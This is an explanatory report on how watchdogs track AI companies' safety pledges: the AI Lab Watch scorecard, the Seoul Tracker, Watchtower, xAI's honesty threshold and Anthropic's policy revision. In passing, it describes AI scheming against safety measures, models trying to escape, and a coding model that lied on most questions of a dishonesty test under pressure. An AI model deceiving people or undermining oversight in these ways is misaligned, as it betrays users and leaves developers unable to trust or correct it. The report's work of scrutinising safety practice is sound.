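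In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a commenter complained that the scorecard gave OpenAI no credit for pledging 20% of its computing power to safety, which he called a huge commitment. Stein-Perlman replied by quoting the pledge, which was based on OpenAI's capacity in July 2023. He wrote that the amount might look quite small by 2027 because the industry's use of computing power was growing exponentially. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI's capacity doubled every year and it spread the pledged amount evenly over four years, safety work would get 5% of the 2023 capacity each year. In the fourth year, OpenAI would have eight times its 2023 capacity, so safety work would get about 0.6% of the total.

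Another commenter in the same discussion had heard OpenAI employees outside the safety team complain that the team had too much computing power. Kahn's sources told Fortune the opposite a few weeks later. Kahn's account is better supported, since he had half a dozen sources and the comment is second-hand, but the complaint suggests that staff disagreed about what counted as a fair share.

Stein-Perlman doubted that the companies had ever made a third pledge attributed to them. At a summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models before release. Politico later reported that most of the companies had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute early access. Stein-Perlman asked several of them whether they had promised to. Nobody had published the terms of the agreement. An entry based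 on Sunak's speech would record only what a politician said the companies had agreed to, so a compiler would still need a statement from the companies before accusing any of them of breaking their word.

Journalists came to him for this kind of analysis. A year after the first White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* got its main examples from him. He said that OpenAI's "bug bounty", which pays outsiders who report flaws, excluded problems with its models. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the White House text explicitly mentions self-replication. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company didn't test specifically for self-replication but did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be considered a precursor.

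Meta's reply confirms the factual part of the complaint, but doesn't settle whether Meta broke its pledge. The White House commitments applied only to models above a certain level of capability, so anyone compiling a dossier would have to name a Meta model that reached it. The case on bug bounties is even weaker. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the wording was so loose that a scheme excluding many model problems "arguably complies". If so, the pledge is mainly at fault, and "technically met, with major exclusions" would be a fairer label than "broken".

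Stein-Perlman had a different difficulty comparing companies on his page of "integrity incidents", such as lies and broken promises. In the discussion of AI Lab Watch's *New page*, a reader was pleasantly surprised by how short the Google DeepMind section was and asked how much to read into it. "Read a bit into it", Stein-Perlman answered, but he warned that he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and heard more about Anthropic. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic talked and promised more, which was good but gave them more opportunities to slip. He said he knew of no incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, apart from Musk's personal conduct, because xAI never talked about safety.

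Every dossier that counts broken pledges has the same bias against companies that make many pledges. A company that makes forty pledges and breaks four will have a longer entry than one that makes none, even though it has kept 90% of its pledges. Stein-Perlman had planned to compare the companies' integrity but gave up because he had little confidence in his overall judgements.

### Conditional pledges

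In the post announcing his list, Stein-Perlman also argued that when a company identifies a good action, it should usually announce that it is taking that action and, where relevant, show that it is doing so. An announcement makes the company more likely to follow through, lets it take credit and encourages competitors to do the same. He wanted companies to publish their plans as well, as long as they distinguished them from binding pledges.

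People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a company may not want to promise expensive safeguards against a danger that might never appear. Stein-Perlman suggested that the company could instead pledge to take a certain step if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, as safety frameworks do. Some expensive safeguards also do little good if only one company adopts them. For these, he proposed that a company promise to act if it is assured that all the other leading companies will too, and that it explain how it could get that assurance.

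Google's safety framework describes some safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively", because they would protect society only if other companies adopted comparable ones. This resembles the pledge Stein-Perlman had in mind, but the recommendations aren't binding. Under the pledge, Google would have to act once its rivals gave the required assurance.

He also listed useful pledges that no company had made by May 2024. No company had promised to stop deploying a model that had demonstrably tried to escape, made a concrete commitment about using outside auditors, or pledged never to use agreements that stop people from criticising it. He published the list two weeks after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements.

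A company that ties a pledge to warning signs has a reason to overlook them. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety framework, said the company had been under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models didn't have the dangerous abilities in question. He gave this as a reason Anthropic dropped its binding pledges in version 3.0 of the framework.

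Outsiders can detect this pressure only if companies say which test results would count as a warning sign. In June 2025 Stein-Perlman checked whether they did and published AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. ("Evals" are tests of what a model can do.) OpenAI had reported that its model o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three biology tests, but did not explain why it thought the model lacked dangerous biological abilities. Google DeepMind had published results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores or saying what result would change its mind.

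How a company runs a test can also decide whether a model crosses a threshold. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then raised it to about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten tries, but later gave its models a single try on AI research tasks. AI Lab Watch also found that Anthropic changed its position on one biology test. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said the test was no longer valid for ruling out danger, but with Claude 4 it left out that warning and stated only that its models were below the threshold. Readers can check both Anthropic comparisons in the company's own publications.

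Pledges that depend on competitors carry a legal risk. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a US federal court, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, according to *AI's pacing pact meets its first antitrust test* (Linford, 2026). A company that publishes a conditional pledge by itself has not made an agreement with anyone. But it needs assurance from its rivals before the pledge takes effect, and a court may see an exchange of such assurances as an agreement to hold back. The lawsuit may show how much room the law leaves for Stein-Perlman's proposal.

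### How the scores worked

Stein-Perlman replaced the first scorecard with one that he had rewritten from scratch. He grouped the criteria into categories and gave weights to both, according to how important they were for safety and how much they revealed about a company. A company's overall score is the weighted average of its category scores:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇

Here s is the company's score in a category and w is that category's weight, and the seven weights add up to 100%. The scores that AI Lab Watch gave as up to date on 13 July 2025, about two months before Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site, were:

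| Category (weight) | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (27%) | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention (21%) | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research (14%) | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention (12%) | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security (12%) | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
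| Sharing information on risks (8%) | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning (6%) | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

"Scheming" means that an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. "Extreme security" means protecting a model against top-priority attacks by the world's most capable hackers.

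For Anthropic the sum is:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 27.47

This rounds to the published 27%. More than three quarters of it comes from risk assessment and safety research.

Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI in every category, so no choice of category weights could reverse their order. Google DeepMind beat Anthropic on scheming, security and planning, and could overtake it if those categories counted for more. But if only the planning weight were raised, with the others shrinking in proportion, it would have to go from 6% to about 39% for DeepMind to pass Anthropic. The ranking therefore depends mostly on which criteria Stein-Perlman chose and how he scored the companies on them.

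On the home page, he called the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls" and wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". When he announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers. He replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped people find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

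Another reader called it silly to give scores based on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. A score of 100% would mean that a company met every criterion on Stein-Perlman's list. Anthropic's 27% is its share of the weighted points and does not measure how likely its models are to cause a disaster. A commenter had pointed out when the site launched that a company could rank first and still take unacceptable risks.

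Scores from the scorecard's two versions aren't comparable. Anthropic scored 48% on the first soon after the launch and 27% on the second in July 2025. Stein-Perlman changed the criteria in between, so the drop doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful.

### Objections to the first scorecard

The most detailed criticism came from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In a long comment under the launch post, he wrote that the site was presented as covering extreme risks in general but was mainly about rogue AI (systems that escape human control). He thought Stein-Perlman should say so at the start. The training category gave a company twice as many points for having someone work on "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge) as for red-teaming, which an outsider can assess more easily. Hendrycks called this a "vibes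 check" and believed two other categories rewarded much the same work.

Stein-Perlman kept much of this emphasis. In July 2025 scheming had a weight of 21%, against 12% for misuse by people. By then he said on his home page that he worried powerful AI would cause an existential catastrophe, but only below the table of scores and the category descriptions.

Hendrycks also objected to the points for voluntary promises, which he considered easily broken and not to be trusted. This objection was sound, because a company gets the points as soon as it makes a promise, before it has done anything to keep it. But elsewhere in his comment he made the mistake of treating a promise as evidence of conduct. He was surprised that Microsoft scored 1% for risk assessment, because companies that had signed the White House commitments "are all checking for these hazards". Within months Meta, another signatory,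 told Transformer that it didn't specifically test for one of the hazards named in the commitments.

Hendrycks thought the security scores looked reversed, because Microsoft and Google had spent years protecting valuable systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI were start-ups. He had already made this point about Google on another forum, under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. Stein-Perlman replied that he shared the impression but couldn't find objective criteria for judging the quality of a company's security from public information, and he asked for suggestions. In July 2025, Google DeepMind had the highest security score, at only 5%, and Microsoft had 0%. The low scores probably reflect what companies disclose as much as how well they protect their models.

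Stein-Perlman's clearest concession was on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Hendrycks complained that the scorecard seemed to penalise companies for releasing them, although it wasn't clear that releasing them was bad. A commenter who had given feedback before the launch first thought Hendrycks was wrong, then looked again and called the problem a bug. One criterion allowed a company to release weights if it had assessed the risks properly, but others required safeguards such as identity checks on users, which a company can't enforce once people can run the model on their own machines. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw and that parts of his site contradicted the principle he had meant to apply. He had put little effort into clarifying the point because he didn't think it would change any company's score.

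Hendrycks had several smaller complaints. He said about half the points for internal governance went to whistleblower policies and the absence of agreements not to criticise the company, and none to having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. He also objected to Stein-Perlman's claim that companies other than the leaders published "basically no alignment research" (research on making AI do what its developers intend), since Meta had published dozens of papers under that name. Finally, he wanted points for how companies responded to proposed laws. Stein-Perlman later added a reference page on companies' policy advocacy.

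Hendrycks concluded that the scorecard was "a little too quirky and not ecumenical enough" to put companies under social pressure. Stein-Perlman replied that he disagreed with some of the facts and offered to write a full defence if readers wanted one.

Another reader complained that the site gave no information about its author's credentials and no strong reason to trust it. By July 2025 the site gave his name and motive, but its introduction still listed no qualifications. This omission matters more for the scorecard than for the pledges, because readers can check a quotation against the company's page but can't check in the same way whether scheming deserves a weight of 21%.

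### Corrections and users

Stein-Perlman sent questions to several companies around the time of the launch. For instance, he asked Anthropic whether it still considered itself bound by earlier promises about deployment, and he asked OpenAI what it planned to do with the profit cap. After a week he had one reply, from a person who wrote in a private capacity and answered none of the questions. He published the questions anyway, acknowledging that he hadn't tried hard to get answers and had failed to reach Microsoft.

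Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic then sent corrections and clarified a couple of the company's policies, disclosing two pieces of information that had not been public. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45% to 48%. Most of his questions to Anthropic remained open, and no other company had sent substantive corrections when he reported this. A compiler should correct mistakes no matter who points them out, but if only one company takes part, only the errors that lower that company's score get fixed.

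Readers found the blog useful for checking particular pledges. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) examined whether companies let outsiders test their models. A commenter who had been drafting an item for an effective altruism newsletter on a Politico article about the same question said the post was more informative, although Politico had spent several months talking to experts, and dropped the item. The blog Astral Codex Ten mentioned AI Lab Watch in March and December 2025, according to the *AI Lab Watch* entry in an index of its archive. One mention concerned Stein-Perlman's argument that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, might be powerless.

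*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper, lists AI Lab Watch in its references as a scorecard and analysis of AI companies. The citation shows that researchers considered the site relevant, but not that they adopted its scores.

### After September 2025

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025. He had said at the launch that he planned to keep it up to date and was looking for an institution to take it on. He had been working on it alone, so there was nobody to continue it.

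AI Lab Watch's scores went out of date fastest. Axios reported that in the AI Safety Index of July 2026, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. That index uses different criteria, but it shows how much a ranking can shift between editions. Anyone who cites the AI Lab Watch scores should give their date and not use them to describe a company today. The list of pledges that no company had made can also go out of date, because a single announcement can make an item false.

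The older pledges and Stein-Perlman's notes on them are still useful as a record of what companies promised in May 2024, and may be more useful now that companies have weakened some of those promises. But he no longer adds a note when a company withdraws a pledge or a link stops working, so readers should check for later versions of any pledge they find on the site.

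## The Seoul Tracker and Watchtower

The Midas Project, one of the two nonprofits behind the OpenAI Files, also runs two trackers that cover several companies. The Seoul Tracker grades companies on how well they met the Seoul commitments. Watchtower logs changes to companies' safety policies and cases where the Midas Project thinks a company didn't follow its own policy.

### Grades for the Seoul signatories

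Tyler Johnston announced the Seoul Tracker on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened and the companies' safety frameworks were due. He called it "one opinionated take" on how good the frameworks were as written and, where he had evidence, on how companies had carried them out. He asked readers not to take the grades too seriously. The Midas Project (2025) left out that warning when it publicised the results in a press release nine days later.

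Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six of the sixteen companies got an F. According to the press release, ten companies, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral AI, "failed to publicly fulfill every component" of the commitments. This almost certainly means that each of the ten missed at least one component, not that they fulfilled none, because at least four of them got a better grade than F.

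The other six companies had publicly fulfilled every component, but none got more than a B-, so the grades measure more than compliance. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and probably marked them down for it. It also saw some strengths at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which had addressed dangers that safety researchers had warned about, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or deceives its developers.

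According to The Midas Project's home page, the tracker assesses "five key components". Neither the home page nor the press release names the five or explains how they are combined into a letter grade, though the press release refers readers to the tracker for the details of each rating. The Seoul text doesn't make the five clear either, because AGORA's summary divides it into three outcomes. Someone who knows only the published grade can't recalculate it, whereas a reader of AI Lab Watch could recalculate Anthropic's 27% from the weights on the site.

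Many people had hoped that safety frameworks would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the most trustworthy, but Johnston was disappointed to find little urgency or rigour. He wrote that the frameworks differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks". The assessment of twelve frameworks published in December 2025 independently found their wording too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions.

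*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, mentions the tracker in an account of what came of the Seoul summit.

Johnston planned to keep the tracker up to date "for the foreseeable future". The February results are now out of date in at least two ways. xAI had published only a draft framework by the deadline and published a fuller one that August. Four more companies have also joined the original sixteen, so "ten of sixteen" no longer covers all the signatories. A copy of the Midas Project's home page that mentions the open letter of August 2025 still says that the deadline "has now arrived".

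### METR's list of published frameworks

METR's list has a narrower purpose than the Seoul Tracker. It gives the title and publication date of each company's framework, and the date of the last update for revised frameworks, but it doesn't grade them. In late 2025 the list accounted for all twenty signatories. Twelve had published a framework, and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. METR described the documents from IBM and Samsung separately.

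METR and the Midas Project can disagree about a company without either being wrong:

| Company | METR's list, late 2025 | Midas Project's press release, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework published and later updated | B-, the highest grade |
| Meta | Framework published | Missed at least one component |
| xAI | Framework published and later updated | Missed at least one component |
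| Mistral AI | No framework | Missed at least one component |

The press release groups Meta with Mistral, although Meta has a framework and Mistral had still published none by late 2025. METR's list shows this difference. It also shows that Mistral missed the deadline, so readers don't have to trust METR's opinion on that.

The list is less useful for a document like xAI's draft of February 2025, which consisted largely of placeholders, according to Model Republic, the Midas Project's newsletter. Listing such a draft makes the company appear to have met its pledge, but omitting it requires the compiler to judge that it doesn't count as a framework, and a plain list is supposed to avoid such judgements. Dates help by alerting readers to compare versions when a company published in February and again in August, but they still have to read both to judge which, if either, fulfilled the pledge.

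### How Watchtower handles changes and violations

Watchtower probably dates from 2024. In a funding application late that year, The Midas Project listed "an AI safety change monitoring platform" among the first things it had built. Johnston was the organization's only full-time employee at the time.

According to Model Republic, Watchtower tracks both "changes to and violations of" companies' safety policies. To record a change, a compiler needs two dated copies of the same document with different wording, which software can find by saving a page at regular intervals and comparing the copies. To record a violation, the compiler needs the wording that applied at the time and evidence of what the company did, and a person has to read the policy and decide whether the company violated it.

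A company can delete a pledge from its website without changing its policy, as Anthropic may have done with its White House pledges in March 2025. The pledges had been on a page titled "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", which Anthropic had renamed "Transparency Hub". When the Midas Project posted about the deletion on X, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company hadn't meant to remove the pledges and was "working on a fix", People of Color in Tech reported. He added that this wasn't "a change in substance". The post was still useful because it led Clark to state publicly that Anthropic continued to follow the pledges, and a compiler can now hold the company to that statement as well.

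Readers can compare old and new wording as long as someone has kept the old version. METR does this for several companies' frameworks, and some companies date their documents. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, and its successor, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is dated 30 December. Much of the text is identical, but a comparison turns up some differences that matter:

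| Subject | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not mentioned | xAI states that the framework complies with it |
| Scale of disaster that gets special attention | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Share of restricted biology and chemistry questions a model may answer | Less than 1 in 20 | Less than 1 in 20 |
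| Share of dishonest answers allowed on the MASK test | Less than 1 in 2 | Less than 1 in 2 |

The December framework takes its definition of a disaster from the law and covers smaller disasters than the August framework did. A log of changes would include this but leave out the two limits that stayed the same. A compiler who relies only on the log could miss that these old pledges gained legal force in January 2026, when SB 53 started to require large developers to follow their frameworks.

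The Midas Project also monitors whether companies follow "industry norms", according to its home page. This is reasonable work for a watchdog, but a company that falls short of a norm hasn't broken a pledge unless it promised to follow that norm.

In an article, Model Republic sorts recent entries under three headings. It puts xAI's case under "Ignoring the rules", Anthropic's under "Changing the rules", and Google's under "Evading the rules", along with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the article's subtitle, the companies "aren't following their own rules", which describes some of these cases much better than others.

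### xAI's limit on dishonesty

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure, according to LLM Stats' *MASK*. Testers ask the model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. xAI's dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

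In its August framework, xAI set a dishonesty rate below 50% as its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, on 26 August 2025, gives a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI had run the test on the final version of the model before releasing it, so it knew the result at release.

The Midas Project's account of these facts agrees with xAI's documents, but its account of xAI's defence is less exact. According to Model Republic, xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. The model card doesn't mention the threshold. xAI wrote that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, and that the results therefore "do not currently pose serious concerns". It suggested that the high rate might be partly due to its safety training, which teaches the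 model to answer every request that doesn't show clear intent to do something prohibited.

xAI's defence is hard to square with another passage in the card. The company wrote there that people could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model, and gave this as its reason for running nearly all the tests it had run on Grok 4, its main model. So xAI considered the model general enough to need the honesty test, but specialised enough that failing it didn't matter.

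xAI had a better defence in its framework. In a section on deployment decisions, it wrote that for a particular type of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example was a model with dangerous hacking abilities that it might give to trusted defenders. xAI could have argued that the clause also covered a coding model. But in the model card, it didn't mention the clause or describe any benefits that outweighed the risk. If the clause excuses a release without such an explanation, the limit hardly restricts xAI.

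The entry can fairly record that xAI exceeded its own limit. It should also mention the deployment clause, because a reader who sees only the limit will think xAI had left itself no exception. Even so, this is the best supported of the three cases, because xAI supplied both the limit and the result as dated numbers.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch also noticed the conflict, and pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI hadn't directly acknowledged violating its framework. xAI still hadn't replied to him when he republished the post in AI Lab Watch's newsletter a week later. He thought the pledge was nearly worthless anyway, because MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning AI that pursues harmful aims of its own. A model could lie on almost half the questions and still stay under the 50% limit.

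Model Republic argues that a coding agent poses a greater risk of escaping human control than a chatbot. It may be right, since an agent can run code and edit files, but the model's 71.9% result on MASK doesn't show that, because xAI ran the test without the software that lets the model act as an agent. The result shows how the model answers questions under pressure. Finding out whether it deceives people while working on their code would take a separate test.

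The same article says that xAI's next model in the dispute, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". The threshold is a limit on dishonesty, so 49% is probably the dishonesty rate, mislabeled. LLM Stats supports this reading, since it gives the model a score of 51%. Grok 4.1 Thinking would then have passed by one percentage point.

The xAI case also shows why a compiler shouldn't rely on what companies report about themselves. In November 2025, three months after the release, the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's framework as published and "substantially implemented", based on xAI's own answer to a survey.

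### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. According to the newsletter Model Republic, the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The newsletter quotes Google's safety framework as calling for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

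The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to release. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would mean the public used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

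That suspicion is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it because companies often work on several releases at once. The score comparison is also inconclusive because it is between the updated Deep Think and the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. A mode that spends more time on each problem can score much higher with the same underlying model. A comparison with the earlier version of Deep Think would show how much of the improvement came from the update.

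But the pledge, as quoted, applies to any update that materially improves performance, even one without a new underlying model. The Midas Project therefore doesn't need to prove which model Deep Think was using, and Google's first answer doesn't explain why the old evaluations were enough. If the update accounted for a large part of the jump from 31.1% to 84.6%, the pledge required new evaluations.

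Google's second answer may supply them. The quoted sentence requires Google to carry out evaluations, while the Midas Project had asked whether it had published any. Google could have complied with that sentence by testing the updated Deep Think without publishing the results. It could also have broken the pledge by testing only after the launch or too narrowly to cover the new abilities. Google could settle this by publishing the dates and a summary of the additional evaluations. Until it does, "compliance unverified" would be a more accurate label for the entry than "Evading the rules".

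The two answers are also hard to reconcile. Google had no obvious need for more evaluations if the old ones applied in full, and if it had already run more, the spokesperson could have said so in the first answer. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a press officer who didn't yet have all the facts. The Midas Project was right to ask twice and print both replies, because a reader who saw only the first would think Google had done no new testing.

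### Anthropic's two documents

Model Republic calls Anthropic's case the most important of the group. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and already had a detailed safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. According to the newsletter, the new document is much thinner, sorting risks into tiers without committing Anthropic to specific safeguards for each. Anthropic was then legally bound by the vaguer document, while the more detailed one remained voluntary.

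The article includes Google's replies to the Midas Project but none from Anthropic about the compliance framework. It also doesn't quote any promise by Anthropic to use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the law. Without such a promise, Anthropic broke no pledge by publishing a second document. It responded to an incentive in SB 53, which punishes a company for departing from its framework but not for writing an undemanding one. A company that copies its most ambitious pledges into the legally binding document takes on a risk that its rivals can avoid.

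The newsletter mentions the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the law's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standards. Ball may be right about legislators, but Anthropic had already written detailed standards for itself, so its compliance framework can't be thin because the company didn't know what to include.

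Anthropic then changed the voluntary document too. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's unconditional 2023 pledge to pause training and deployment if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures, and Anthropic now decides at its own discretion whether to continue, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that the company will instead publish "Risk Reports" and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", so that outsiders can see what dangers it has found and what it plans to do about them.

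### Whether an open revision breaks a pledge

Anthropic was open about what it had done, and two of the people involved publicly explained why. Holden Karnofsky's reason was that the old policy pressured Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities, since finding such abilities could force a commercially devastating slowdown. Model Republic reports that he considers this pressure real but doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

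This is a serious argument, and the evidence from AI Lab Watch supports it. Stein-Perlman had shown how much test results depend on choices such as the number of attempts a model gets at a task. A company that wants a particular result has many chances to make these choices in its own favour, possibly without noticing. If a dangerous result no longer stops development, the company has less to lose by reporting one honestly. Karnofsky's argument can also be tested. If Anthropic starts to state plainly in its risk reports that a model is dangerous or that its safeguards are inadequate, the new policy will have produced information that the old one discouraged. If the reports are always reassuring, that would be evidence against his argument.

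Jared Kaplan cited competitors as the reason, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. If Anthropic stopped and the others didn't, the most advanced models would soon come from companies that may take less care, and Anthropic would have less money for safety research and less influence over the industry. There is some evidence that the other companies take less care. In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ and ranked every other company lower, according to Axios. Model Republic accepts much of this reasoning and concludes that the old policy failed because it "applied to Anthropic alone".

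But competitors also existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Kaplan pointed to how fast AI has advanced since then, which may well have made a pause a bigger sacrifice than the company expected. That doesn't mean people in 2023 should have read the pledge as depending on what rivals did. Anthropic could have written that condition into the policy, as Stein-Perlman later recommended for safeguards that work only if everyone adopts them. OpenAI added such a condition in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

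In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient", because the investors and chip suppliers who pay for AI development wouldn't tolerate the cost. Engadget mentions that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month as it revised the policy, and suggests that its ethics may be getting greyer as its valuation rises. That doesn't refute Kaplan, because a company can have both a commercial motive and a good argument for a change. Karnofsky openly includes the commercial pressure in his account.

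Whether Anthropic broke a pledge depends first on what it had promised about revisions. The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, signatories must even keep updating their policies. So a revision isn't a breach by itself, and a tracker that treated every revision as one would penalise companies for improving their frameworks.

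The timing of a revision also matters. A company that releases a model its policy forbids has broken its pledge, even if it rewrites the policy a week later. If it rewrites the policy first and releases the model within days, it has followed the letter of the policy but given outsiders no real chance to object. A useful entry would therefore put the date of a revision next to the dates of the releases just before and after it.

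A company also can't cancel one pledge by revising another. At Seoul, Anthropic and the other signatories promised governments that they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. That promise is separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.0 of the policy doesn't repeal it. Companies choose their own thresholds, so Anthropic has a lot of freedom in how it complies. But if it concluded in a risk report that a model exceeded its thresholds even with safeguards, and went ahead anyway, it would break the Seoul pledge, even if it had openly revised its own policy. Compilers checking whether Anthropic is breaking its word should look for such a case, which the new risk reports may make easier to find.

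Some people will have relied on the old pledge. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2024 because it had promised to pause can't undo two years of work by leaving. The company's notice and explanation matter little to that engineer. This is a good reason to criticise the revision, even though it is wrong to call the pledge "broken".

Revisions like this one also affect what a tracker can find in future. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* argues that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now has a robust commitment against releasing AI that it considers highly dangerous. If that is right, these companies have fewer firm pledges left to violate. A tracker that counted only violations would make them look more reliable because they had promised less.

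## Two scoring exercises: the White House study and the AI Safety Index

Scoring every company on the same list avoids favouring those that promise little. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the eight White House commitments, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on a longer list of safety practices, many of which no company had promised to follow. The two exercises use different evidence and different judges, and both differences affect what a score means.

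### From eight pledges to thirty items

The White House text doesn't define what would count as keeping a pledge. Wang and colleagues therefore divided it into thirty items a scorer can answer yes or no, each based on an excerpt from the text. They split each pledge into between two and seven items. For example, the pledge on research into societal risks became four: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

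The researchers gathered each company's blog posts, system cards, technical reports and product policies as evidence. For every company and item, they also ran a standard query through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and reviewed the documents it found. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, arguing that this was fairer because companies could then control their scores by deciding what to publish. The OpenAI Files would lose much of their evidence under this rule, including everything that Murati and Sutskever told colleagues in private.

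Two of the study's four authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is generous. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, and the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between that and perfect. They also refined the criteria as they discovered disagreements, rather than fixing them before seeing the evidence.

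The White House study publishes every score with a reason, and with a source where the researchers found one, so a company or a reader can contest a single item. But it doesn't describe giving companies a chance to check their scores before publication. MIT Technology Review had written to the seven original signatories about the same pledges in July 2024 and got replies from all except Inflection.

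### One item from pledge to score

The pledge on protecting model weights commits companies to setting up a "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Such a programme looks for employees who might steal or leak the weights. Under the rubric, a company gets the point if it "implements insider threat detection programs in relation to their models or AI services". Wang and colleagues dropped "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, probably because an outsider can't judge either.

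They then scored the companies as follows:

- **Anthropic: 1.** Its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme as part of a security standard. No other company earned the point with a document.
- **Salesforce: 0.** It sells insider threat detection to customers, but nothing clearly showed that it uses such a programme for its own AI systems.
- **Palantir: 1.** Wang and colleagues didn't consider this data analysis company a developer of frontier models, so they gave it the point automatically.

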